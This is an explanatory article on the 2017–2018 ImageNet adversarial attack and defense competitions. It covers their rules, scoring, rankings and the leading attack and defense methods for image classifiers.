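# The ImageNet adversarial attack and defense contests of 2017 and 2018, and whether their rankings predicted lasting robustness

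## What the contests were meant to measure

Three public contests in 2017 and 2018 ran programs that attack image classifiers against classifiers built to resist them: the NIPS 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defenses, the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses 2018 (CAAD 2018) and the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Independent teams submitted the attacks and defenses, and the organizers ran and ranked them. All three contests based their tasks on ImageNet, a widely used collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, or on a reduced version of it. A high rank in a defense track was supposed to indicate that a classifier would resist deliberate attempts to make it fail. Researchers later attacked several of the same defenses with more knowledge and scored them more strictly, so the rankings can be checked against those results.

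### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) changed the pixel values of a photograph of a digital clock, none by more than 16 on a scale of 256 levels. A ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, labelled the result a space heater. To a person, such changes are invisible or look like faint noise. A non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is much harder.

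Some limit on the change is necessary, since an attacker could otherwise replace the clock with a picture of a heater. The contests used two measures of the change. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If four pixel values go from 100, 120, 140 and 160 to 103, 116, 140 and 160, the changes are +3, −4, 0 and 0. The L∞ distance is then 4, and the L2 distance is √(9 + 16) = 5.

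NIPS 2017 and CAAD 2018 set a perturbation budget, written ε, which was the largest L∞ change an attacker could make to an image. The Adversarial Vision Challenge instead measured how small an L2 change could be and still fool a classifier. The two measures can give very different results for the same change. A color image of 64 × 64 pixels holds 12,288 values, three per pixel. Adding 1 to every value gives an L∞ distance of 1 and an L2 distance of about 111, while changing a single value by 111 gives the same L2 distance but an L∞ distance of 111. An L∞ limit therefore lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, and a classifier that resists such changes will not necessarily resist changes that are small in L2.

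### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), written by the organizers of the 2017 contest, distinguishes three levels of access to the target model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and all its weights, and can compute its gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel value would affect the model's error. An attacker with only query access can send images to the model and see its output, which may be a probability for every class or just the winning label. An attack that relies on the label alone is called decision-based. An attacker with no queries has to use a transfer attack, which means finding images that fool a surrogate model of their own and hoping the same images also fool the target.

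*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) defines the same levels more formally. Its white-box attacker knows the training procedure, the architecture, the training data, the random numbers used in training and the final weights. The attacker without queries knows the training procedure and the architecture, and so what kind of defense to expect, but not the random numbers or the weights. The third attacker has the same knowledge and can also query the model. If the model returns probabilities as well as labels, this attacker can estimate gradients by changing the input slightly and measuring how the probabilities change.

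By this standard, attackers had little information in the contests without queries. In NIPS 2017, they targeted an unknown classifier, and the rules did not disclose how a rival had trained it.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

Most attacks of the period descend from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

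$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its true label and *J* the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the true label less probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry per pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive, negative or zero. Every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. A targeted attack instead uses the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step. In the best-known demonstration, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, the model labels a panda image "gibbon" after each pixel value changes by an amount corresponding to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

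Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. In a model that computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε*mn*. With 12,288 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 1, the output shifts by about 123 although no input has moved by more than 1. The same L∞ distance therefore allows a larger change in the output as images get larger. Deep networks are not linear, but they argue that the networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

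One large step is a crude way to climb a curved surface. The iterative form of FGSM, also called the basic iterative method, takes many steps of a smaller size α:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big\}$$

The clipping operation pulls any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, uses the same update but begins at a random point within the budget:

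$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad u \text{ uniform in } [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^n$$

Kurakin and colleagues point out that the name is confusing, because the basic iterative method also projects its result back into the allowed region and differs only in not starting from a random point.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images from two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs), and the final loss was nearly the same each time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, so a model that withstood PGD should also withstand other such attacks. This made PGD a natural standard for white-box tests. FGSM was never suited to that role. Carlini (2018) writes in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that its inventors meant it to illustrate the linearity of networks, and that nobody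 should rely on it alone to judge a defense.

### Transfer between models

Researchers had noticed early that an image that fools one network often fools another with a different architecture. An attacker without access to the target depends on this. Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet with a single-step attack at a budget of 16. The Inception v3 network misclassified 22.0% of clean images, 69.6% of adversarial examples computed from its own gradients, and 43.8% of those computed on another network, Inception v4.

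Kurakin and colleagues report transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. Attackers can improve their odds by building one example against several surrogates at once, since a change that fools all of them probably exploits a weakness that other models share. Iterative attacks beat single-step attacks on the model that supplies the gradients, but Tramèr and colleagues report that they transfer at lower rates. The strongest attack in a white-box test may therefore not be the strongest in a contest without queries.

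### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The most direct defense is adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the classifier to label them correctly. FGSM made this cheap enough to be practical. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues brought one network's error on FGSM examples down from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later wrote the goal as a problem with two nested parts:

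$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the budget, that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights θ that keep the average of those worst losses low. If the loss at the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change to that image will do much harm. In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an attack to approximate it.

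Testing a model against a weak attack can make it look more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to ImageNet using single-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined the resulting Inception v3 model. It misclassified only 26.6% of single-step examples computed from its own gradients but 36.3% of those computed from an undefended Inception v4, so the attack worked better when it didn't use the defended model at all. When they took a small random step before computing the defended model's gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%.

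This is called gradient masking. Training had bent the loss surface sharply around each image, so the local gradient gave attackers no useful direction, but many adversarial examples remained close to the image. Other defenses mask gradients in different ways, such as including an operation with no useful derivative. In every case, attacks that follow the gradient fail, but the boundaries between classes stay roughly where they were, so an attacker who finds a direction another way, often from a surrogate model, still succeeds.

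Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. It takes some of its training examples from other, fixed models, whose gradients the network being trained cannot distort. To test the method, they transferred 20 attacks from models not used in training and recorded the most damaging. The error rate of Inception v3 under that attack was 40.8% with ordinary single-step adversarial training and 33.4% with the best ensemble version. The new method brought no comparable gain against white-box iterative attacks. It suited transfer attacks, the only kind that the NIPS 2017 contest would run.

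### The case for a contest

Gradient masking shows why an author's own test of a defense is weak evidence. The defense may stop every attack the author tries but fail against another. Kurakin and colleagues note that someone with a new attack cannot easily tell whether it is strong or whether they implemented the defense badly, and someone with a new defense cannot tell whether it works or has just not been tested against the right attack. Ordinary machine learning avoids this problem because the test data come from the same source as the training data, whereas here an opponent chooses the test data.

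Carlini offers an analogy from cryptography. A cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places can be broken by shifting the letters back. Switching to 14 places defeats the known attack but adds no security. He had reason to make this point, because he and his co-authors had found that over half the defense papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, claimed significantly more robustness than their defenses provided.

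A proof would establish that a defense is robust, but deep networks are hard to analyze that way. Kurakin and colleagues presented the contest as something between a proof and self-testing. Independent teams write the attacks, both sides want to win, and no one can choose a weak opponent. Kurakin and colleagues considered this much closer to real security than self-testing, though less conclusive than a proof. They warned that a self-tested defense may fail against a later attack that the defender did not anticipate. The same is true of a defense tested in a contest, because the contest includes only the attacks entered that season.

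Another weakness was that attackers had little incentive to target unusual defenses. An attack in NIPS 2017 earned points for every defense it fooled, so a team did best by targeting the models that most defenders were likely to use. A defense could therefore survive without being robust, because nobody had a reason to attack it specifically.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) made a related criticism in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, their proposal for the third contest. They argued that resisting generic transfer attacks is much easier than resisting attacks designed for a specific model, and that only model-specific attacks really test robustness. Their contest therefore let attackers query each defense.

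### The three contests

The table draws on the organizers' accounts, including one by the Shanghai hacking contest GeekPwn (2018) for CAAD 2018 and *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), the final report on the third contest. For the CAAD 2018 rules, it also draws on *CAAD 2018* by Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), who took part and found the rules nearly identical to the previous year's.

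| Contest | Dates | Organizers | Images | Attacker's access to the target | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | July to 1 October 2017 | Google Brain | New, secret images compatible with ImageNet | No queries | L∞, budget from 4 to 16 |
| CAAD 2018 | May to October 2018 | GeekPwn, with Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Dawn Song | Secret, ImageNet-like images | No queries | L∞, budget of 32 |
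| Adversarial Vision Challenge | 18 July to 1 November 2018 | University of Tübingen, with Google Brain and EPFL | Secret images for Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64 pixels, 200 classes) | Up to 1,000 queries per image, label only | L2, as small as possible |

The Neural Information Processing Systems conference, which hosted the first and last contests in the table, was called NIPS until 16 November 2018, when its board changed the acronym to NeurIPS, according to Gizmodo. The Adversarial Vision Challenge had announced its results a week earlier, so its proposal uses "NIPS 2018" and later writing uses "NeurIPS 2018". The 2017 contest appears as "CAAD 2017" in some papers, including the one by Xie and colleagues.

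Attackers in the three contests did not have the weights or gradients of rival entries, but they did have public models. Tramèr and colleagues released their ensemble-trained network after the first development round of NIPS 2017, and most of the top final defenses built on it. Attackers could compute that network's gradients as often as they liked, so only some defenses faced something close to a white-box attack on their main component.

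White-box tests of complete entries were not part of the contests' scoring. Brendel and colleagues ran four gradient-based attacks, with full access to the models, on the three winning defenses of the Adversarial Vision Challenge. Xie and colleagues ran PGD against their own winning entry in CAAD 2018, so that evidence is again not independent.

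## Rules and standings of the two contests without queries

NIPS 2017 and CAAD 2018 had the same three tracks: non-targeted attack, targeted attack and defense. The winning defense scored 95.3% in 2017 and 50.6% in 2018. The 2018 contest allowed larger changes to the images and used much stricter scoring, so the drop does not mean that defenses got worse.

### The evaluation in NIPS 2017

Google Brain announced the contest in May 2017. Teams could test their programs in development rounds on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September, but only the final round, with a deadline of 1 October, counted toward the ranking. The organizers gave all participants the 1,000 images used in the development rounds but kept the 5,000 images used in the final round secret.

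None of these photographs had appeared in a public dataset, so teams were unlikely to have tuned their programs to them. The organizers labelled them with a classifier trained on ImageNet and then checked the labels by hand, which tends to select photographs that a standard classifier gets right. Sharma and colleagues found that an undefended Inception v3 network misclassified only 3.1% of the unaltered development images, compared with the 22.0% that Tramèr and colleagues had measured on ImageNet itself. Defenses in the contest therefore started with much higher accuracy than they would have had on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

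The organizers divided the images into batches of 100 and drew a perturbation budget for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. Every attack program received the same images and budget for a given batch. Targeted attacks also received the wrong label they had to make a classifier assign to each image.

Each program had 500 seconds per batch, including start-up time, on a machine with 24 GB of memory and an NVIDIA Tesla K80 graphics processor. The organizers' system stopped any program that exceeded this limit and moved on to the next batch.

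An attack that exceeded the budget was not disqualified, but it gained nothing, because the system clipped every returned image back into the permitted range. With a budget of 8, for example, a value raised from 120 to 140 was lowered to 128.

Every defense then classified the output of every attack. The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses. With 50 batches for each of the 156 attacks, each defense had up to 7,800 batches to label, or up to 834,600 across all defenses. The organizers used 100 virtual machines in Google's cloud, each running one program on one batch at a time. If every defense had taken its full 500 seconds on every batch, the machines would have needed about 48 days for the defenses alone. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the time limit to the cost of computation.

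An attack that crashed or timed out earned nothing for the images it failed to produce, and a defense that did so earned nothing for the images it failed to label. The organizers also ignored any attack with missing images when they scored the defenses, and any defense with missing labels when they scored the attacks. Otherwise an attacker could have gained points with images that crashed or slowed a classifier, and the contest was supposed to measure only how accurately the defenses classified.

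### Scoring by averages

Let *A* be the set of attacks that produced every image, *D* the set of defenses that labelled every image, and *N* the number of images. Let *I*ₖ be the *k*-th image, *y*ₖ its true label and *t*ₖ the target label for a targeted attack. An expression in square brackets equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The score of a non-targeted attack *a* was the share of all cases in which a defense gave a wrong label:

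$$S_{\text{non-targeted}}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k\big]$$

A targeted attack earned a point only when the defense gave the target label:

$$S_{\text{targeted}}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k, t_k)) = t_k\big]$$

A defense *d* earned a point for each correct label, whichever attack had made the image:

$$S_{\text{defense}}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

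This last quantity is the average score. The set *A* includes attacks from both tracks, so the defense lost a point when a targeted attack produced any wrong label, even if it wasn't the target label.

The sizes of *A* and *D* follow from the published results, which give the leading entries' raw points as well as their final scores. Dividing the points by the score gives the largest number of points an entry could have earned. For the winning defense and the winning non-targeted attack, both by the team TSAIL, the division gives:

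$$\frac{691{,}044}{0.953164} \approx 725{,}000 = 145 \times 5{,}000$$

$$\frac{410{,}363}{0.781644} \approx 525{,}000 = 105 \times 5{,}000$$

145 of the 156 attacks counted toward the defense scores, and 105 of the 107 defenses counted toward the attack scores. The other 11 attacks and 2 defenses must have failed on at least one image.

Each of the 145 counted attacks accounted for about 0.69 percentage points of a defense's score. A defense that mislabeled every image from one attack could still score 99.3% by classifying all the other images correctly. A team could therefore do little to lower a rival's score with one good attack, and it lost little if its own defense ignored an unusual one.

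Many of the 145 attacks were weak. Only 91 non-targeted attacks were entered, so at least 54 of those counted must have been targeted. Kurakin and colleagues describe targeted attacks as much weaker than non-targeted ones. Many of the non-targeted attacks were also weak. Plain FGSM, the single-step method from 2014 that the organizers entered as one of their baselines, came 44th, so about half of the non-targeted entries fooled the defenses less often than it did. A defense could therefore earn a high average score largely by resisting attacks that gave few defenses trouble.

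### Standings in NIPS 2017

The table gives the five best entries in each track and the best baseline, with scores as percentages.

| Place | Defense | Score | Non-targeted attack | Score | Targeted attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3 | TSAIL | 78.2 | TSAIL | 40.2 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4 | Sangxia | 77.7 | Sangxia | 36.9 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5 | Stanford & Sun | 77.4 | FatFingers | 36.8 |
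| 4 | erko | 91.2 | iwiwi | 76.9 | Anil Thomas | 36.5 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1 | toshi_k | 75.6 | WNP | 34.8 |
| Best baseline | Ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 (56th) | 77.3 | FGSM (44th) | 34.6 | Iterative targeted attack (24th) | 20.0 |

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, won all three tracks. It led the defense track by 3.0 percentage points, about the weight of four attacks in the score. The defenses in third, fourth and fifth place were 0.4 percentage points apart, less than the weight of one attack, so one more or one fewer strong attack could have changed their order. TSAIL's lead was smaller in the non-targeted attack track, where it beat Sangxia by 2,514 points out of a possible 525,000.

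The scoring formula does not exclude a team's own attacks, although Preferred Networks, a Japanese company that entered the non-targeted track, described the defense score as an average over other teams' attacks. TSAIL could have prepared its defense for its own two attacks. Complete success against both would have contributed only 1.4 percentage points, less than half its lead over iyswim, so this possible advantage does not explain TSAIL's first place.

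The best baseline defense was the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, a public network that the organizers entered without further protection. It scored 77.3%, and about half of the submitted defenses did worse. Sharma and colleagues later found that TSAIL's winning defense misclassified 1.7% of the clean development images. In the final round, which used different photographs, it misclassified 4.7% of the attacked images. On that rough comparison, the average attack added only about three percentage points to its error rate.

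Kurakin and colleagues did not take scores above 90% to mean that the problem was solved. After the contest, they also computed worst-case scores, which count only the most damaging attack on each defense. These scores were far lower, but they did not affect the ranking.

The time limit constrained attacks more than defenses. Four of the five best non-targeted attacks took between 421 and 497 seconds for a typical batch, close to the limit of 500. The fifth, from the team iwiwi, took 76 seconds because the team had trained a network beforehand to produce the altered images. The five best defenses took between 51 and 129 seconds, so they could have used several times more computation per image.

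### What changed in CAAD 2018

Registration for CAAD 2018 ran from 10 May to 31 August 2018, and teams could enter more than one track, according to *GeekPwn 2018 so you think you can fool AI* (2018), a TechNode article that GeekPwn sponsored. GeekPwn reported nearly a hundred teams in the contest. The prizes totaled $100,000, with $16,000 for first place in each track, $9,000 for second and $6,000 for third.

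Accounts of the 2018 rules differ on whether the scoring of defenses changed. Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks, list a larger perturbation budget and tighter computing limits, and they call the format otherwise identical to that of 2017. Xie and colleagues, who won the defense track, also report a new scoring rule for defenses. The results fit the report of a new rule, since many defenses finished below 1%. An average score could fall that low only if nearly all of the attacks, including the weak ones, succeeded on nearly every image.

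The budget was 32 for every image, twice the 2017 maximum and more than three times the average of the four 2017 values, and teams knew this in advance. The increase favoured attackers, particularly in the non-targeted track, where almost any additional change to an image helps. Sharma and colleagues took a network trained for a budget of 16 and doubled the changes it made. Defenders could also design for a known budget, and the same team tried a defense that kept only the coarsest information in each pixel value to remove changes of up to 32.

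Entries now had 1,000 seconds for 1,000 images, or one second per image instead of five, although the organizers provided a faster graphics processor, the NVIDIA Tesla P100. The shorter limit mostly affected attackers. TSAIL's 2017 defense had typically needed half a second per image on the slower processor, but its non-targeted attack had needed more than four seconds.

Sharma and colleagues tested that attack under the new rules. They kept its eight surrogate models but cut the number of steps from ten to seven, and it came seventh in a development round. The attack lost only three steps despite the large cut in time, which suggests that the faster processor made up for much of it. They concluded that a slightly reduced version of the 2017 winner would not be enough. They turned instead to a network trained in advance, as iwiwi had done, because such a network does most of its computation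 before the contest and needs very little time per image.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Under the new rule, a defense earned credit for an image only if it correctly classified every adversarial version of that image, from every attack. In the notation used above, the score is:

$$S_{\text{all-or-nothing}}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\prod_{a\in A}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

The product is 1 only if every factor is 1, so a defense gets no credit for an image if even one attack on it succeeds. The defenses in CAAD 2018 faced 48 attacks. A defense that resisted 47 of them on every image and failed against the other on every image would have an average score of 97.9% and an all-or-nothing score of zero.

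The score also depends on whether different attacks succeed on the same images. Suppose a defense is 95% accurate against each of the 48 attacks. If all of them succeed on the same 5% of images, the defense scores 95%. If the errors are independent, the defense classifies about 8.5% of images (0.95⁴⁸) correctly under every attack. Real attacks fall between these cases, since they often use the same surrogate models and exploit similar weaknesses.

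An all-or-nothing score cannot exceed a defense's accuracy against its most damaging attack, and adding attacks can lower the score but never raise it. Weak attacks, which had raised everyone's average in 2017, no longer helped. The rule favoured defenses without an obvious weakness and gave little credit for stopping most attacks but not all. This is closer to what a real defender faces, because an opponent can choose the attack that works.

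The attack tracks apparently kept their 2017 scoring. An attacker still did best by fooling as many defenses as possible, even though a single strong attack could now decide a defense's score.

### The use of published code

The NIPS 2017 rules required participants to release their code, so entrants in CAAD 2018 could start from the previous year's best programs. Sharma and colleagues tested their attacks against the top two defenses of 2017 during development.

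NorthwestSec, which placed third in the targeted track and fourth in the non-targeted track, worked in a similar way. According to *[读论文]CAAD-2018 Targeted Attack方向季军技术报告*, a Chinese blogger's notes on the team's technical report, the team compared the public attacks, chose the one by toshi_k, which had come fifth in 2017, and changed its surrogate models and settings. They tuned its step size on 1,000 images against the public defenses. The team also used TSAIL's 2017 defense.

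The 2018 attackers could therefore study any defense that reused a published design, see where it failed and adjust their attacks. Unpublished defenses were much harder to prepare for in this way. Defenders could also test new designs against the strongest attacks of 2017.

### Standings in CAAD 2018

GeekPwn announced the top five teams in each track in November 2018 without giving their scores. The defense scores in the table come from Xie and colleagues.

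| Place | Defense | Score | Non-targeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FAIR & JHU | 50.6% | ysharma1126 | ysharma1126 |
| 2 | TSAIL | 40.8% | Labmem2018 | TSAIL |
| 3 | ysharma1126 | under 10% | TSAIL | NorthwestSec |
| 4 | dlight | under 10% | NorthwestSec | Teaflow |
| 5 | Kunlin | under 10% | Teaflow | RNG |

FAIR & JHU was the team of Xie and colleagues, from Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University, and ysharma1126 was the team of Sharma, Le and Alzantot. More than 20 defenses took part. In 2017 only 4.3 percentage points had separated first place from fifth, but in 2018 more than 30 points separated second from third. The third-place defense, from ysharma1126, lost over 90% of the images to at least one attack, and the ranking alone does not show how much weaker it was than TSAIL's.

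Some of the same people led the defense track in both years. Xie and his supervisor Alan Yuille belonged to iyswim, which came second to TSAIL in 2017, and their new team beat TSAIL in 2018 with an adversarially trained network. They had used random resizing the year before, so their repeated success is evidence of their skill, not of whether the 2017 defense had lasted.

TechNode had listed Zhu Jun, a professor at Tsinghua, among the contest's advisers and judges, and GeekPwn later named him as the TSAIL team's instructor. This overlap matters less than it would in a stage contest, because judges have much less discretion when the ranking comes from running programs against secret images.

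### The on-stage contests

GeekPwn also held live contests in 2018, called CAAD CTF. CTF stands for "capture the flag", a type of security contest in which teams try to break into one another's systems. The results of the live contests are easy to confuse with those of the online contest, partly because several teams took part in both.

The earlier event took place in August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. An announcement that the user LG_Cat posted on the Hak5 forum describes six rounds. In each round, a team received an unfamiliar image and had to make another team's classifier label it as an object chosen by the judges. Attackers got no information about their opponents' models, not even examples of how those models labelled images, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Against the sample attack and defense Tsinghua University TSAIL team again won* (2018). TSAIL came first among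 six teams, according to *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018) by KEEN, the security company whose chief executive founded GeekPwn.

The October event, held in Shanghai on the 24th, had two stages and was again for six teams. IYSWIM, represented by Xie and his co-author Yuxin Wu, came first, followed by OWLET and TSAIL. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese hackers crack Amazon code so that anyone can be Arnold Schwarzenegger*, the tasks were to make recognition systems mistake a spacecraft for a stone, missiles for safe objects, and the television host Jiang Changjian for the actor Arnold Schwarzenegger.

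The Schwarzenegger task used Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. Amazon does not publish Rekognition's weights, so the attack was not white-box. Wu told Yicai Global that he had prepared with open-source code for FaceNet, a face-recognition system from Google, which suggests that the team built its image using a surrogate model. IYSWIM succeeded within 20 minutes, while the other five teams made about 90 unsuccessful attempts. The number of attempts suggests that contestants could submit images repeatedly and see the service's responses, which the online contest did not allow.

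## How the leading defenses of NIPS 2017 and CAAD 2018 worked

In NIPS 2017, the defenses in first, second and fourth place altered each image before passing it to existing classifiers, and all three used the same public network. The winner of CAAD 2018 instead trained a new network on adversarial examples, which took far more computing power than most teams had.

### The public network

The public network was the Inception ResNet v2 of Tramèr and colleagues, which was also the organizers' best baseline. In each training batch, they replaced half of the images with adversarial examples. They made each example by taking one gradient step toward the class to which a source model gave the lowest probability. The source was either the network in training or one of two fixed, ordinary networks, an Inception v3 and an Inception ResNet v2. Training took 175 passes through ImageNet on 50 machines.

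The defended network had an error rate of 20.2% on unaltered ImageNet photographs, compared with 19.6% for an undefended Inception ResNet v2. The most damaging transfer attack tested raised its error rate to 27.0%, compared with 44.4% for the undefended network.

The network also came first among 70 entries in the first development round, with 95.3%. After its release, it scored only 77.3% in the final round, where the winning score was also 95.3%. The two rounds used different images and attacks, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But at least three of the five best non-targeted attacks in the final used the network as a surrogate.

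Few teams could train a better network. Sharma and colleagues call adversarial training on ImageNet computationally impractical and point out that attackers also had the published networks. Defenders therefore needed a method that took little computation and that attackers had not seen. Altering the image before classifying it met both needs. An attacker could compute the gradients of the network alone but did not know how the defense would change the image.

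### The guided denoiser

TSAIL's winning defense in 2017 put a denoiser in front of each classifier. A denoiser is a network that receives a noisy image and outputs a cleaner one. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained one in the obvious way, by minimizing the difference between the denoised image x̂ and the clean image *x*:

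$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_1$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The researchers placed this denoiser in front of Inception v3 and attacked the classifier at a budget of 16, using gradients computed from Inception v3 alone. The denoiser removed 62% of the pixel difference between the attacked and clean images, but accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% of Inception v3 without the denoiser.

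To find out why, they measured how far the noise had displaced the output of each layer. If *f*ₗ is the output of layer *l* and *x*ₚ the noisy image, the relative displacement is:

$$E_l = \frac{\lVert f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\rVert_1}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert_1}$$

The noise left by the denoiser was small in the image but grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network, it had almost as much effect as the original attack and much more than random noise. Liao and colleagues call this error amplification.

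The earlier example of a weighted sum shows how this can happen. With 12,288 inputs and weights of 0.01 or −0.01, changing each input by 1 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by about 123. If the changes have random signs instead, most of them cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 1.1. A denoiser that removes 90% of the attacker's change still leaves a shift of about 12, eleven times the effect of full-strength random noise. A deep network computes such sums in every layer, so the direction of the leftover noise matters as well as its size.

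Liao and colleagues solved the problem by changing the loss. Instead of comparing pixels, they compared what the classifier computed from the two images:

$$L_{\text{guided}} = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

In each training step, they ran the clean image and the denoised image through the classifier and compared the outputs of layer *l*. They then sent the gradient back through the classifier to adjust the denoiser, keeping the classifier's weights fixed. One version used the last convolutional layer, whose features the network uses to compute its classes. Another used the logits, the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Neither version needed the true labels, but a third did because it trained the denoiser directly on the classifier's errors.

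All three guided denoisers worked much better than the pixel denoiser. Against transfer attacks from Inception v4 at a budget of 16, Inception v3 was 41.0% accurate without a defense, 55.7% with the pixel denoiser, and between 71.1% and 72.2% with the guided ones. An Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training was 62.0% accurate.

The denoiser's output differed more from the clean originals, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images did, so its name is somewhat misleading. Liao and colleagues concluded that the network removed some of the attacker's noise and added changes that made the image easier to classify. These changes also helped a classifier that the denoiser was not trained with. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 raised the accuracy of a ResNet under the same transfer attacks from 48.6% to 72.7%, close to the 74.6% achieved by a denoiser trained with the ResNet itself.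 The defense also worked on 250 classes left out of training when the denoiser was trained on the other 750.

The denoiser was a U-net, a network that shrinks an image into coarser and coarser maps, then enlarges them again, with direct connections between the two halves at each resolution. The connections let fine detail bypass the coarsest map, where it would otherwise be lost. Inception v3 classified 76.7% of clean images correctly without a denoiser, 58.3% with a simpler denoiser that lacked these connections, and 75.3% with the U-net and the pixel loss.

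The U-net also estimated the noise instead of redrawing the picture. If *x*\* is the adversarial image and *dx̂* the estimated noise, then:

$$\hat{x} = x^* - d\hat{x}$$

This makes the task easier, because the network only has to output zeros to leave an image unchanged.

For the contest, TSAIL took 20,000 photographs from the ImageNet training set, 20 per class, according to Kurakin and colleagues. The team altered them with 14 kinds of attack, all at a budget of 16. Most were iterative attacks on several models at once. The team then trained a denoiser for each of four classifiers, using the loss on the last convolutional layer. Two of the classifiers, an Inception v3 and the Inception ResNet v2, were public networks with ensemble adversarial training. The other two, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101, had ordinary training. The defense averaged the logits from the four pairs of denoiser and classifier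 and chose the class with the highest average.

This took much less computation than adversarial training. Liao and colleagues made 210,000 adversarial images from 30,000 photographs and trained on them for at most 30 passes, using six graphics processors. That is at most about 6 million images, counting repeats, compared with about 224 million for the public Inception ResNet v2.

The savings came partly from using a fixed set of attacks. A user of TSAIL's published code, *Guided-Denoise*, first runs all the attacks and saves the resulting images, then trains the denoiser on them. The denoiser therefore never trains on attacks designed to get past it. Liao and colleagues recognized that the denoiser's performance depended on how well the training attacks represented other attacks. They suggested generating attacks during training and adding images from networks trained to attack, the method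 iwiwi used in the same contest.

### Random resizing and padding

The second-place defense, from the team iyswim, needed no training at all. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random operations in front of the public Inception ResNet v2. In the contest version, the defense:

1. resized the image from 299 × 299 pixels to a random size from 310 × 310 to 330 × 330;
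2. placed it at a random position in a frame of 331 × 331 pixels and filled the rest with zeros;
3. flipped it with a probability of one half;
4. classified the result, repeated the process for 30 random patterns and averaged the predictions.

An image with sides of *s* pixels can start in any of 331 − *s* + 1 columns and as many rows. At size 310, this gives 22 × 22 = 484 positions, but at size 330 only 2 × 2 = 4. The total over all 21 sizes is:

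$$\sum_{s=310}^{330} (331 - s + 1)^2 = 3{,}794$$

Flipping doubles this to 7,588, but the patterns are not equally likely. If the defense chooses each size with the same probability, a particular position comes up once in 84 draws at size 330 and once in 10,164 at size 310.

In their other experiments, Xie and colleagues allowed sizes from 299 to 330, which gives 12,528 patterns without flipping. They narrowed the range for the contest to improve accuracy. With the narrower range, the network also never receives an image at its original size, which is the size an attacker would normally have used to compute the changes.

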